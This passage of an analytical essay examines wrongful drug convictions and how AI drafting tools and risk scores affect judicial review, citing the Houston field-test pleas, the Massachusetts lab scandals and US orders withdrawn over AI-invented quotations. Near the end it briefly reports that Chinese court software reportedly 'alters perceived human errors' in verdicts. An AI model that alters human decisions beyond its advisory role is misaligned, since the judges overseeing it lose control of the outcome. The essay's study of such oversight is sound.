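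A judge can avoid this by choosing the sentence before looking at the statistics, as with a draft. A large gap between the two would then be a reason to reconsider, and perhaps to find a factor that the judge overlooked or that the database does not record. Starting from the statistics and looking for reasons to depart from them would be quicker, but the accused would then have to show why his case is not average.

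## Errors in drug convictions and the checks that find them

A sentence can match those in every similar case and still be wrong, because the accused may never have had any drugs. A material error is a mistake that could change the verdict, the offence or the sentence. Some material errors begin in a police car or a laboratory before anyone drafts a judgment, and others begin when a person or a program writes it. Where an error began largely determines which check can find it.

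| Where the error begins | Example | Checks that can find it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence | A field test gives a positive result for a harmless powder | A new test | Comparing the draft with the file |
| A record that omits or misstates something | The charge gives the wrong specimen number | Comparison with the original documents; a defence challenge | Reading the judgment alone |
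| Wrong law | The draft applies a pure-weight threshold to the total weight | Appeal; a defence challenge | A new test |
| Text the drafting software invents | A confession the accused never made | Comparison with the file; a defence challenge | Looking for contradictions within the draft |

A later audit can find any of these errors if the auditors repeat the right check, but the accused may have served the sentence by then. Software that compares a draft with the file should be good at finding invented confessions and wrong numbers. It can't detect false evidence in the file, and the best-documented failures in drug cases began with such evidence.

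### Guilty pleas in Harris County

In August 2010, police in Houston, Texas, stopped Amy Albritton's car and found a white crumb on the floor. An officer put a piece of it into a vial of pink liquid that turns blue on contact with cocaine, and recorded a positive result. Albritton said she was innocent. By her account, her court-appointed lawyer told her she could take 45 days in the county jail or risk two years in prison, and she pleaded guilty within 48 hours of her arrest. The chemical in the vial also turns blue with more than 80 other compounds, including some acne medicines and household cleaners, according to *Busted*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation.

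Six months after the arrest, Houston's laboratory analysed the crumb and found no drug. The laboratory tested all drug evidence, even if it took years, whereas about 62% of American laboratories did not test it after a guilty plea, according to a 2013 federal survey. The prosecutor had already asked for permission to destroy the crumb, but it was still available to test because nobody had finished the paperwork.

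The laboratory emailed results like this to the Harris County district attorney's office, where hundreds of messages piled up in an inbox. In early 2014 a newspaper reporter, Eric Dexheimer, noticed that courts had reversed 21 drug convictions across Texas because of such results. He phoned Inger Chandler, the prosecutor in charge of reviewing old convictions, who then found the inbox. Chandler eventually identified 416 cases from January 2004 to June 2015 in which someone had pleaded guilty and the office had not acted on a conflicting laboratory result. In 251 of them, the substance was not a controlled drug. Some of the errors in the 416 cases had gone uncorrected for about ten years. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2016* credits Chandler with spotting the pattern and does not mention Dexheimer's call.

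Other published totals differ because they cover different groups of cases. ProPublica studied 212 cases that began with arrests by Houston police, while ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests showed roadside drug* gives a figure for the whole county. The registry includes only people formally cleared. It listed 140 drug exonerations in the county, of which 94 followed a field test. In the rest, officers had mistaken something harmless for a drug.

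All 212 people pleaded guilty, and 93% of them went to jail or prison. Their median time from arrest to plea was four days, compared with 22 days for people who had drugs but whose field test had shown the wrong drug or whose recorded weight was wrong. Some of the 212 probably believed they were carrying drugs, since 162 had a criminal history involving drugs. The other 50 had no such history, and even someone who believes they are carrying cocaine doesn't possess it if the substance is something else.

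Fathom analysed these cases with ProPublica, and its *Busted in Numbers* found that in 14% of them the laboratory had cleared the substance before the plea. A simple program that matched laboratory results to the court's list of hearings could have stopped those pleas without drafting any part of a judgment.

### How many people this affects

*Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), a report from the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania, provides the best national estimate of how many people field tests wrongly implicate in drug crimes, about 28,800 a year. The report estimates that American police make 1.55 million drug arrests a year. In a survey, police departments reported using colour-changing field tests in about half of their drug arrests, which implies 773,000 such arrests nationally. Data from seven sources indicated that, on average, 3.7%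 of the suspected drugs police sent to laboratories contained no controlled substance. The estimate applies that share to the 773,000 arrests.

The 3.7% covers everything police sent to the laboratories, whether or not they had tested it first, so it is not the error rate of field tests, which nobody knows. It may overstate that rate, because a substance that has tested positive is more likely to be a drug than an untested one, or understate it, because samples often never reach a laboratory if the accused pleads guilty. The seven figures ranged from 1.3% to 6.6%, so the total would be uncertain even without these problems. The total also counts arrests, although Miller and colleagues sometimes write as if every arrest ended in a conviction.

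Many prosecutors' offices probably let people plead guilty to drug possession before a laboratory has tested the substance. In one survey, 16 of the 18 offices that responded allowed this. That is a small sample, but ProPublica found the same practice in more than a dozen cities.

The number of known errors also depends on whether counties look for them. The United States recorded fewer exonerations in 2017 partly because Harris County was running out of old drug cases to correct, according to The Texas Tribune's *Fewer exonerations in Texas' Harris County drove national rate lower too* (2018). After reading ProPublica's article, prosecutors in Multnomah County, Oregon, checked their own guilty pleas since 2010 and found five people to clear.

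### One hundred coherent files

Suppose police seize 10,000 suspected drugs in a year, and 500 of them are not drugs. A field test flags all 9,500 real drugs, but it also wrongly flags 100 of the other 500 substances. The accused in all 9,600 cases plead guilty before any laboratory analysis. The test has wrongly flagged 20% of the substances that were not drugs, but only about 1% of the convictions are wrong. A judge who knew that 99% of the convictions were right might reasonably think that the test worked well.

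Each of the 100 files is consistent. The police report describes a white powder, the test form records a positive result for cocaine, the charge alleges possession of cocaine, and the accused admits it. A program that looks for contradictions would find none of the 100 errors. The charge and the admission may both rest on the field test rather than provide further evidence. Albritton pleaded guilty after her lawyer told her that the test proved the case.

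A drafting program could also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the file records a "positive field test for cocaine" and the draft states that "the substance was cocaine", a reader of the draft would not know that no laboratory had confirmed the result.

The software would be more useful if it reported when a file has no laboratory certificate. It would flag all 9,600 files, so the flag would not distinguish innocent defendants from guilty ones. But the court could refuse to convict anyone until the certificate arrived, and the laboratory tests would then clear the 100 innocent defendants.

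### Two chemists in Massachusetts

Laboratory testing can catch errors in drug cases only if chemists test the samples and report the results honestly. Annie Dookhan joined the Hinton state laboratory in Massachusetts as a chemist in November 2003. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. She admitted turning negative samples into positive ones on at least a few occasions. She also forged an evidence officer's initials and falsified reports meant to show that the testing machine worked properly.

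A judge or a program comparing one of Dookhan's certificates with a draft judgment would have found that they matched. The warning signs were outside the case files. Dookhan consistently reported results much faster than any other chemist at the laboratory, and the directors played down her colleagues' concerns. Comparing the chemists' output each month could have prompted someone to retest her samples. Instead, allegations surfaced in June 2011, more than seven years after she started, and she confessed in August 2012.

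Dookhan's work may have affected more than 40,000 cases. She acknowledged that she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly, so an accused person had almost no way to prove that a particular certificate was false. In an unusual step, the court required judges to presume serious government misconduct if she had signed the certificate before the accused pleaded guilty. The accused still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about the misconduct.

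In April 2017, nearly six years after the first allegations, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases (*Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach*, 2017). Prosecutors had agreed to drop the cases they would not or could not retry, and many of those defendants probably did have drugs, so the figure is not a count of innocent people.

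Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's Amherst laboratory, stole drugs from samples and used them. She also consumed the laboratory's standards, the known drugs that chemists need for testing, according to Justia's *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General*. The state admitted that the misconduct had lasted nearly a decade, according to a brief from the ACLU of Massachusetts (2017). After Farak's arrest in January 2013, members of the attorney general's office withheld evidence that would have helped defendants. A lawyer, Luke Ryan, found the evidence in November 2014, according to a chronology by Musgrave.

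The first dismissal order, in April 2018, covered an estimated 11,000 convictions in 7,700 cases, according to a news report reposted by IAPE (2018), an association for people who manage police evidence. In October the court widened the relief to include everyone whose drugs the laboratory had tested between January 2009 and January 2013, as well as people convicted of methamphetamine offences while Farak worked there, WBUR (2018) reported. Extending relief beyond Farak's own tests makes sense because tampering with the standards could make other chemists' results unreliable too. The final total passed 24,000, but the figure refers to convictions in some headlines in the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Press coverage of Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* and to charges in others, so it should not be compared directly with the number of Dookhan cases.

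### Three corrections in Changhua

Software is more likely to catch mistakes in paperwork. On 16 January 2025, Taiwan's Changhua District Court convicted a man of using a Category 2 drug three times and imposed a combined sentence of nine months, which he could exchange for a fine. The judgment, *臺灣彰化地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度簡字第36號* (2025), adopts the prosecutor's facts and evidence by reference, with three corrections. Nothing in it indicates that the court used software.

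| Entry | Prosecutor's papers | Judge's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original specimen number | 113G21 | 113G021 |
| Urine specimen number | Ending in U0196 | Ending in U0168 |
| Time of one use | About 12.08 p.m. on 26 September 2024 | Some time in the 96 hours before that |

A program could find both wrong specimen numbers by checking every specimen number in the prosecutor's papers against the laboratory reports. The missing zero is probably harmless, because a reader could guess which specimen the prosecutor meant. The other number, U0196, is more worrying because it looks valid, and a judge reading only the prosecutor's papers would have had no reason to doubt it. If it belonged to someone else, the judgment would have cited another person's urine as evidence against this man.

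Spotting the wrong time takes more knowledge. Presumably, the 96 hours are how long a urine test can detect the drug, and 12.08 is when the man gave the sample. A program would need a rule that distinguishes when a sample was given from when the drug was used. The difference can matter in Taiwan, where prosecution may depend on whether someone used drugs within three years of leaving treatment.

A drafting program that received only the prosecutor's papers would have copied all three mistakes. If it also had the laboratory reports, it might have corrected the numbers without telling anyone. That would be risky because the laboratory's number could be the wrong one. It would be safer for the program to show the judge both numbers and their sources. But matching numbers can't prove that the urine in the bottle was his. The court would need the record of who handled the sample, or perhaps a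 DNA test.

### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders in civil cases that contained text AI had apparently invented. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had ruled on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2025), the opinion attributed two invented quotations to the defendants, including that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

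The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that an early draft had reached the public record by mistake, without the usual review. He had banned such use only verbally and now put the ban in writing. Neals also pointed to a footnote in the replacement opinion that mentioned the withdrawn one, in response to Grassley's complaint that the replacement did not mention it.

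On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to another letter from Grassley (2025), his order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the case. Both sides noticed the errors, according to the Magnolia Tribune, and the state's lawyers consulted their opponents before asking for a correction two days after the order. Wingate replaced the order the next day but called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them.

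After Grassley asked, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents, and that an early draft had again gone out without final review. A second clerk now checks every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Wingate explained that "clerical" had meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in legal reasoning, but the word poorly describes the inclusion of four witnesses who were not in the case.

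Both judges blamed a skipped review, so their orders provide little evidence of how well judges spot errors in drafts they read. The orders also show how much courts rely on the parties to catch errors. Lawyers who knew the record found Wingate's errors within two days, while the New Jersey opinion stood for about three weeks. If a program invented a witness in a drug judgment after a guilty plea, the prosecutor would have little reason to object, and the accused might no longer have a lawyer working on the case.

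Such errors could recur in any court that uses these tools. A Quebec judgment has also contained false citations. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that more than 60% of 112 American federal judges surveyed had used an AI tool in their work at least once.

### Why appeals miss errors after guilty pleas

An appeal court usually works from the record of the original case. After a trial, that record includes testimony, objections and the judge's rulings on them. After a guilty plea, it may contain little more than the charge and the defendant's admission, which concedes the fact an innocent person would need to dispute. An appeal judge reading any of the 100 coherent files would find an admission that the powder was cocaine and nothing to contradict it.

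The accused may not know that there is anything to appeal. Albritton could deny that the crumb was cocaine, but the laboratory result took six months, and nobody told her about it until ProPublica's reporters phoned in August 2015. The Changhua judgment gives the accused 20 days to appeal, which would have passed long before a result like hers arrived. Albritton had also already served her time, 21 days in jail.

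Appealing can be risky too. Some defendants in the Dookhan cases had pleaded guilty after the prosecutor agreed to drop a more serious charge. They feared that if they won a new trial, the prosecutor would bring that charge back, perhaps with a mandatory minimum sentence. The Massachusetts court acted in 2015 to reduce this risk.

Miller and colleagues calculated that 81% of Americans exonerated of drug crimes had pleaded guilty, compared with 12% of those exonerated of other crimes. Drug cases are unusual because a laboratory can later show that the crime never happened. In June 2016, a Texas appeal court overturned Albritton's conviction. It accepted that her plea was not knowing and voluntary, because she had not seen the laboratory result. The court could do this only because new evidence had come from outside the original record.

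Often no such evidence exists. As the National Registry of Exonerations points out, a laboratory test can't clear an innocent person who pleads guilty to possessing real drugs that belong to someone else. If the drugs were found in a shared flat, for example, the wrong person could be convicted even though the laboratory certificate was correct. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens.

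### Testing before conviction

Requiring a laboratory result before conviction would prevent most errors like Albritton's. In the Taichung case of the two small bags, the court already had a hospital's analysis. In 2015, Harris County's district attorney banned plea deals in possession cases that lacked a laboratory report. Dismissals then rose by 31%, mainly because laboratory tests had cleared the accused.

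The drawback is that an innocent person may have to wait in jail. Harris County's laboratories took about two weeks, but people typically waited three weeks to see a judge, long enough to lose a job or a home. The office later allowed deals without a test if the accused would serve no further time. That exception helps people get out, but it gives an innocent person in jail a strong reason to plead guilty.

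Miller and colleagues suggest releasing people accused of simple possession while they wait for the laboratory result. They also propose conditional pleas, in which the accused pleads guilty at once but can withdraw the plea if the laboratory then finds no drug. Testing would have to be compulsory, because prosecutors could otherwise offer a shorter sentence to anyone who waived it. A conditional plea seems better than keeping people in jail until the test is done or convicting them without one, although an innocent person would still have a conviction until the result arrived.

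None of this would have stopped Dookhan, because her certificates were the laboratory results. A second laboratory could retest a random selection of samples without knowing the first result. The state could also send in samples it knew were harmless and see whether any came back positive.

### Links, logs and random audits

To catch errors in the text, a court could require the software to link every finding to a page in the file. A claim that the accused confessed would need a link to the interview or the hearing. The four declarations in Wingate's order would have had nothing to link to, and a search for the exact words would have exposed the false quotations in Neals's order. Someone still has to open the links, because a program can cite a real page that does not support the statement. Links also can't show what a draft leaves out or whether a certificate is genuine.

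A log should record which version of the software produced the draft, which documents it received, what text it produced and who approved the final version. The court's filing system could then reject any order without a recorded approval, which would probably have stopped both American drafts. Logs also help when a fault is discovered years later. In Massachusetts, records of which chemist had handled each sample allowed a task force to list about 40,000 cases. A court could not make such a list if it didn't record which judgments it had drafted with software.

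Random audits are needed because nobody complains about an error they don't know about. In the invented example, 100 of the 9,600 convictions are wrong. If auditors retested the substances from 100 randomly chosen cases, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. With 300 cases, the chance would be about 96%. Rereading the same 300 files would find nothing, so an audit needs fresh tests as well as a check of the text. Retesting is possible only if someone keeps the samples, and the prosecutor in Albritton's case wanted to destroy the crumb.

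Auditing 300 cases would find only about three of the 100 errors on average. The court would learn that it had a problem, but about 97 people would still have wrongful convictions unless it checked the remaining cases.

### Reopening every affected case

A fault in drafting software could cause the same error in many cases. Suppose an update makes a program treat the total weight of a powder as the weight of pure drug. In Taiwan, someone with 30 grams of powder containing 18 grams of methamphetamine would wrongly face the six-month minimum sentence. If one person appealed and won, the appeal court would correct that person's judgment and leave the others in place.

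With a good log, the court could find every judgment drafted with that version and compare the total and pure weights on the laboratory certificates. Software could do most of this in an afternoon. A fault that made the program leave out defence evidence would be much harder to trace, because someone would have to reread each file. The court might then need a presumption like the one in the Dookhan cases, so that the accused would not have to prove which omission had influenced the judge.

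Massachusetts first expected affected people to come forward one by one. By January 2017, more than four years after the scandal broke, over 20,000 of them had not received adequate notice that they could do so. The court refused to cancel every conviction at once, but it required prosecutors to act first by dropping the cases they would not or could not retry. The remaining defendants would then get proper notice and a lawyer if they could not afford one. According to ACLU of Massachusetts figures quoted in the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to Vacate 21,587 Drug Conviction Cases*, 98.5% of the eligible cases ended in dismissal.

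Overturning convictions in bulk clears some guilty people as well as innocent ones. Reviewing each case separately avoids that but leaves out people whom nobody can find. By mid-2016, Harris County had overturned 119 convictions in cases without a controlled substance, and at least 172 such convictions remained. Prosecutors had hired private investigators to find some of the defendants, and others did not want to deal with the courts again, even to clear their names.

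A court can correct criminal records without waiting for people to reply. The Massachusetts plan included such corrections, along with letters, a telephone hotline and notices translated into eight languages. Correcting records this way might have helped Albritton, whose letter from the prosecutors went to an old address in July 2014. By her account, a hotel restaurant had turned her down for promotion after a background check showed the conviction.

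## Whether a judge really reviews the draft

By reading the draft carefully, a judge can prevent a wrong conviction that a court might otherwise undo only years later, if at all. Courts that use drafting software rely on this reading as their main safeguard. The judge's signature proves that the judge accepted the text, but not whether the judge spent an hour comparing the draft with the file or ten seconds scrolling to the last line.

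Review is meaningful when the judge examining the draft has the time, information and power to reach a different result. Meaningful review depends on five conditions.

| Condition | What the judge needs in a drug case | What can reduce the review to a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to compare the draft with the file | A target of one judgment every few minutes |
| Access to the evidence | The laboratory certificate, the interview record and the defence's submissions | Seeing only the software's summary |
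| Competence | Knowing, for example, that a threshold counts only the pure drug | Relying on a calculation that the judge can't check |
| Freedom to disagree | Power to change the facts, the verdict and the sentence | A system that lets the judge edit only the wording |
| No penalty for disagreeing | A career that does not depend on agreeing with the software | An alert to a supervisor after each disagreement |

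A judge who has all of this may still approve most drafts, and should if the drafts are right. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that judges are signing drafts without reviewing them.

Public pressure is unlikely to make courts meet these conditions, because even a cursory human review seems enough to win back most people's trust. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated algorithms' decisions as less fair than humans'. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed.

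Legislation can also leave open how closely a person must review AI output. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* requires the responsible official to make each criminal justice decision and forbids decisions without human involvement, but it sets no minimum standard for that review.

### The pull of a finished draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. In a drug case, a judge might accept a draft that cites a confession the defendant never made, or fail to notice that it omits the defence's explanation for why the defendant had scales. Omissions are harder to catch because the draft contains no sentence for the judge to question.

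Anchoring, the influence of initial information on later judgments, can affect people even when they have no reason to trust the source. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI advice, cites an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in which irrelevant numbers from dice influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions.

Suppose a judge would have chosen five months in prison for a possession offence, but the draft proposes eight. The judge thinks eight is too harsh and changes it to seven. The court would record this as a disagreement with the software, yet the accused would serve two extra months because of the draft.

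Text may work as an anchor too. Martin argues in *The AI Law Professor*, a column for the legal technology company Thomson Reuters, that an AI draft is especially seductive because it looks like a lawyer's work. This is plausible, but it is commentary, not evidence about judges. Most of that evidence concerns risk scores, which courts have used for much longer than AI drafts.

### Virginia's risk score

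In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and earlier convictions. The state set a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of offenders. If someone scored below it, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter jail term.

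*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below and just above the cutoff score. The two groups had almost the same scores but different recommendations, so any jump in sentences at the cutoff probably came from the recommendation. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

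The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they did not always follow it. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment received one, and judges appeared to use the score less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Some of this disagreement arose because judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, an aim of sentencing that the score didn't include. Young people reoffend more often, so they received higher risk scores. After courts began using the score, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

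Discretion did not always help defendants. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar problem in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Judges need the freedom to disagree with a recommendation, but courts also have to check how judges use that freedom.

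Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The recommendation made low-risk drug offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration. Tulane University reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed it, compared with 25.71% of those imprisoned despite it. The lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, took this as a sign that the tool identifies people who can safely avoid jail. But judges chose whom to imprison. If they noticed dangers not reflected in the score, those people would have reoffended more often anyway, and the gap would be evidence of good judgement.

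Virginia's figures also reflect plea agreements, not only judges' views. Most felony convictions there come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence often agree the sentence before the judge approves it.

### Two trials of pretrial scores

A randomised trial avoids the problem of judges choosing which advice to follow, because chance decides which cases come with advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge received a risk score only if the number was even. The judge then either released the arrested person on a signed promise to return or required a cash deposit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge chose release on a promise in 705 of 943 cases without the score and in 705 of 948 cases with it.

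*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations, because equal totals can hide changes in individual cases. The decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. Showing the judge the recommendation therefore brought a net five to six decisions in every hundred into line with it.

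The judge's error rate did not change. An error meant releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or requiring cash from someone who would have done neither. Following every recommendation tended to produce more errors, mainly because the score recommended cash too often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a language model made the decisions worse, although current models are much stronger than those of 2024.

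Utah's trial comes closer to the way a Taiwanese judge convicts on the papers. The judge decides on bail from a file, without a hearing or any argument from the defence. The file contains the charges, a police officer's statement of a paragraph or two, any criminal records the judge looks up and, in half the trial, the score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Without the score, cases where the judge required cash but the recommendation would have been release made up 52.7% of all cases. With the score, this share fell to 46.1%.

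Utah judges who saw a recommendation to release someone still required cash about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when they had not seen it. Overall agreement with the score rose by about 6 percentage points, much as in Wisconsin. These judges did not defer to the score even though they had thin files, perhaps because they already had firm habits about bail.

Laboratory studies point the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They conclude that research so far shows no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They also describe an American study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm by departing from it. Those judges seemed to use useful facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse gave too much weight to an address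 in another state, which was a poor predictor of whether someone would cause trouble before trial.

### From a score to a page of prose

These studies are good evidence that judges do not automatically obey machines, but much weaker evidence that judges would find the mistakes in a draft judgment.

Rejecting a draft takes a judge more work than ignoring a score, because the judge has to write a replacement. In Virginia, judges still had to decide what to do after looking at the box, whereas a draft conviction already contains a verdict, a penalty and the reasons for both, so the judge only has to approve it. If convenience explains part of automation bias, drafts should produce more of that bias than scores do.

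The two tasks also require different skills. A judge needs a view of the defendant to disagree with a risk score, but has to compare a draft with the right page of the file to find a false statement in it. The judge may have to do this for forty statements, all worded with equal confidence. A judge who is very independent about risk scores could still overlook a wrong specimen number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document-drafting tools out of their review, so its reassuring conclusion does not cover those tools.

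Bail researchers can check a decision against whether the person later returned to court. A draft conviction can't be checked against a later event like this, so researchers would have to use cases with known answers or put known errors into drafts themselves.

### Pakistani judges with an AI assistant

The largest experiment with judges and AI text took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. 1,197 judges received an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, and training in how to use it, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course. JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and could search about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. The JudgeGPT training taught judges to check JudgeGPT's answers against the sources.

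Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a typical district, where about a fifth of the judges had the training, the increase was 6.3%. That looks surprisingly large, because if the trained judges produced all of it, each of them would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly.

The judges' writing did not seem to get worse. An AI evaluator compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the experiment began. It chose the later one in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for judges without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the evaluator about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. Still, an AI evaluator may favor AI-assisted prose, and a verdict can be wrong even when the reasons for it are well written.

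The chat logs are the most direct evidence of whether the judge or the assistant was deciding. In nearly 60% of requests, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law. In about a fifth, they had already settled the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the assistant to assess the right decision, produce reasoning or write an order without much input from them. Training led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to check.

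Mehmood and colleagues did not plant errors in the answers and count how many the judges caught, so the judges could have reviewed every answer carefully or hardly at all. Appeals are a poor substitute for such a count when defendants have pleaded guilty, and it will take years to see how many of these judgments higher courts reverse.

Judges had little time for each case. The average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case for both tasks combined.

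### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula shows how much depends on the judge's reading:

errors left after review = N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose software drafts 10,000 judgments, 2% of the drafts contain a material error, and judges catch 60% of those errors. Judges would then catch 120 of the 200 errors, and the other 80 would become part of judgments.

Whether 80 is acceptable depends partly on how many errors judges would make without the software. If judges writing alone made material errors in 1% of cases, they would make 100 in the same 10,000. Judges reviewing drafts would have to catch half of the software's errors to do as well. More generally, the catch rate must be at least 1 − u/e, where u is the error rate of unaided judges.

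Nobody knows u for drug judgments. The judges whom Posner and Saran compared with GPT-5 paid little attention to the law, but their case was very different from a routine guilty plea. Judges may perform worse than courts assume, which would make it easier for a drafting tool to improve on their work. The comparison should leave out errors that neither method could catch, such as a false laboratory certificate.

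The formula assumes that judges never introduce an error into a correct draft. If they wrongly changed 0.5% of the 9,800 correct drafts, they would add 49 errors, bringing the total to 129, more than the 100 they would make alone. A court that only encouraged judges to disagree more often could easily end up with more errors.

If better software reduced the share of drafts with a material error to 0.5%, 50 errors would remain in 10,000 drafts even if judges caught none. But a judge would see only one bad draft in every 200, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare. Judges could catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, even while the total number of errors falls.

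Caseload probably affects the share of errors judges catch more directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that workload influences how people respond to automated advice, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on judges reading drafts. In a hypothetical example, a judge has 40 hours a month for review, enough for 120 full checks against the file at 20 minutes each. The judge catches 60% of errors with a full check and 20% by skimming, which takes almost no time.

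| Drafts per month | Share fully checked | Errors caught | Errors left per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 60% | 80 |
| 160 | 75% | 50% | 100 |
| 240 | 50% | 40% | 120 |
| 480 | 25% | 30% | 140 |

Above 160 drafts a month, the judge with software leaves more errors than the 100 made by judges working alone. In practice, unaided judges would also make more mistakes under such a load, so the software might still result in fewer errors. But a court might buy the software to save time and then fill that time with extra cases, leaving judges less time for the review that was supposed to make the software safe.

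### Explaining only disagreement

Ferrari and colleagues report that, in some contexts, Chinese judges who disagree with an AI ruling must submit a written explanation. They mention this when describing a court system in Hangzhou that began with simple financial cases. They also describe FaXin, a legal AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. When a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, FaXin alerts a supervisor, and the record of the judge's actions counts towards a performance review.

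These descriptions leave out a lot, including which courts have the rule, how detailed an explanation must be and whether it covers drug cases. The rule also fits poorly with Shenzhen's practice, because judges there decide first and so have no recommended verdict to reject.

There are reasonable arguments for requiring explanations. Explanations discourage judges from departing from usual practice on a whim, and they give the accused something to challenge. They can also show developers which circumstances the system ignores.

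Judges have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. Suppose a judge has doubts about 30 recommendations a month and each explanation takes 20 minutes. Rejecting all 30 would take ten hours, while accepting them would take no extra time and would not alert a supervisor. A busy judge would tend to reject only the recommendations that seemed clearly wrong.

A rule that makes judges keep their smaller doubts to themselves matters especially when the software recommends a conviction, because it works against the benefit of the doubt. A judge who thinks the accused probably knew about the drugs, but still has a reasonable doubt, must acquit even without feeling sure that the software is wrong.

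It also distorts supervisors' view. They see every disagreement, including the mistaken ones, but don't notice when a judge wrongly accepts a recommendation. Ferrari and colleagues point out that decisions influenced by AI become training data for later systems. The software could therefore appear more accurate each year because judges had stopped contradicting it.

Virginia provides a rough comparison. Judges there must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of sentences fall within them. The low-risk recommendation only added an alternative punishment to the sentences the guidelines allowed. Judges could ignore it without giving a reason, and fewer than half of the people recommended for the alternative received it. The need to write reasons may explain some of this difference, but there were other differences between the two kinds of advice, such as that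 the guidelines covered the whole sentence and that, in 2009, compliance with them became a formal factor in reappointing judges.

China's court software may do more than advise judges. Chen writes in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that it "alters perceived human errors" in verdicts. If that wording is accurate, judges need to review the software's changes to their own decisions as well as its drafts.

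Under a fairer rule, judges would give reasons whether they agreed or disagreed with the software's recommendation. In a contested case, the judge could write two sentences naming the evidence that mattered most. In routine cases, the court could randomly select one in ten of the cases where the judge agreed with the software and ask for the same explanation. Judges would find it easier to be honest if these explanations were kept out of their performance reviews.

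### Remedies and their tests

Training is the remedy with the best evidence. The Pakistani experiment showed that training changes what judges ask an AI assistant to do, though it did not show that trained judges catch more errors. Other remedies seem promising, but no published trial appears to have tested them on judges who review draft convictions.

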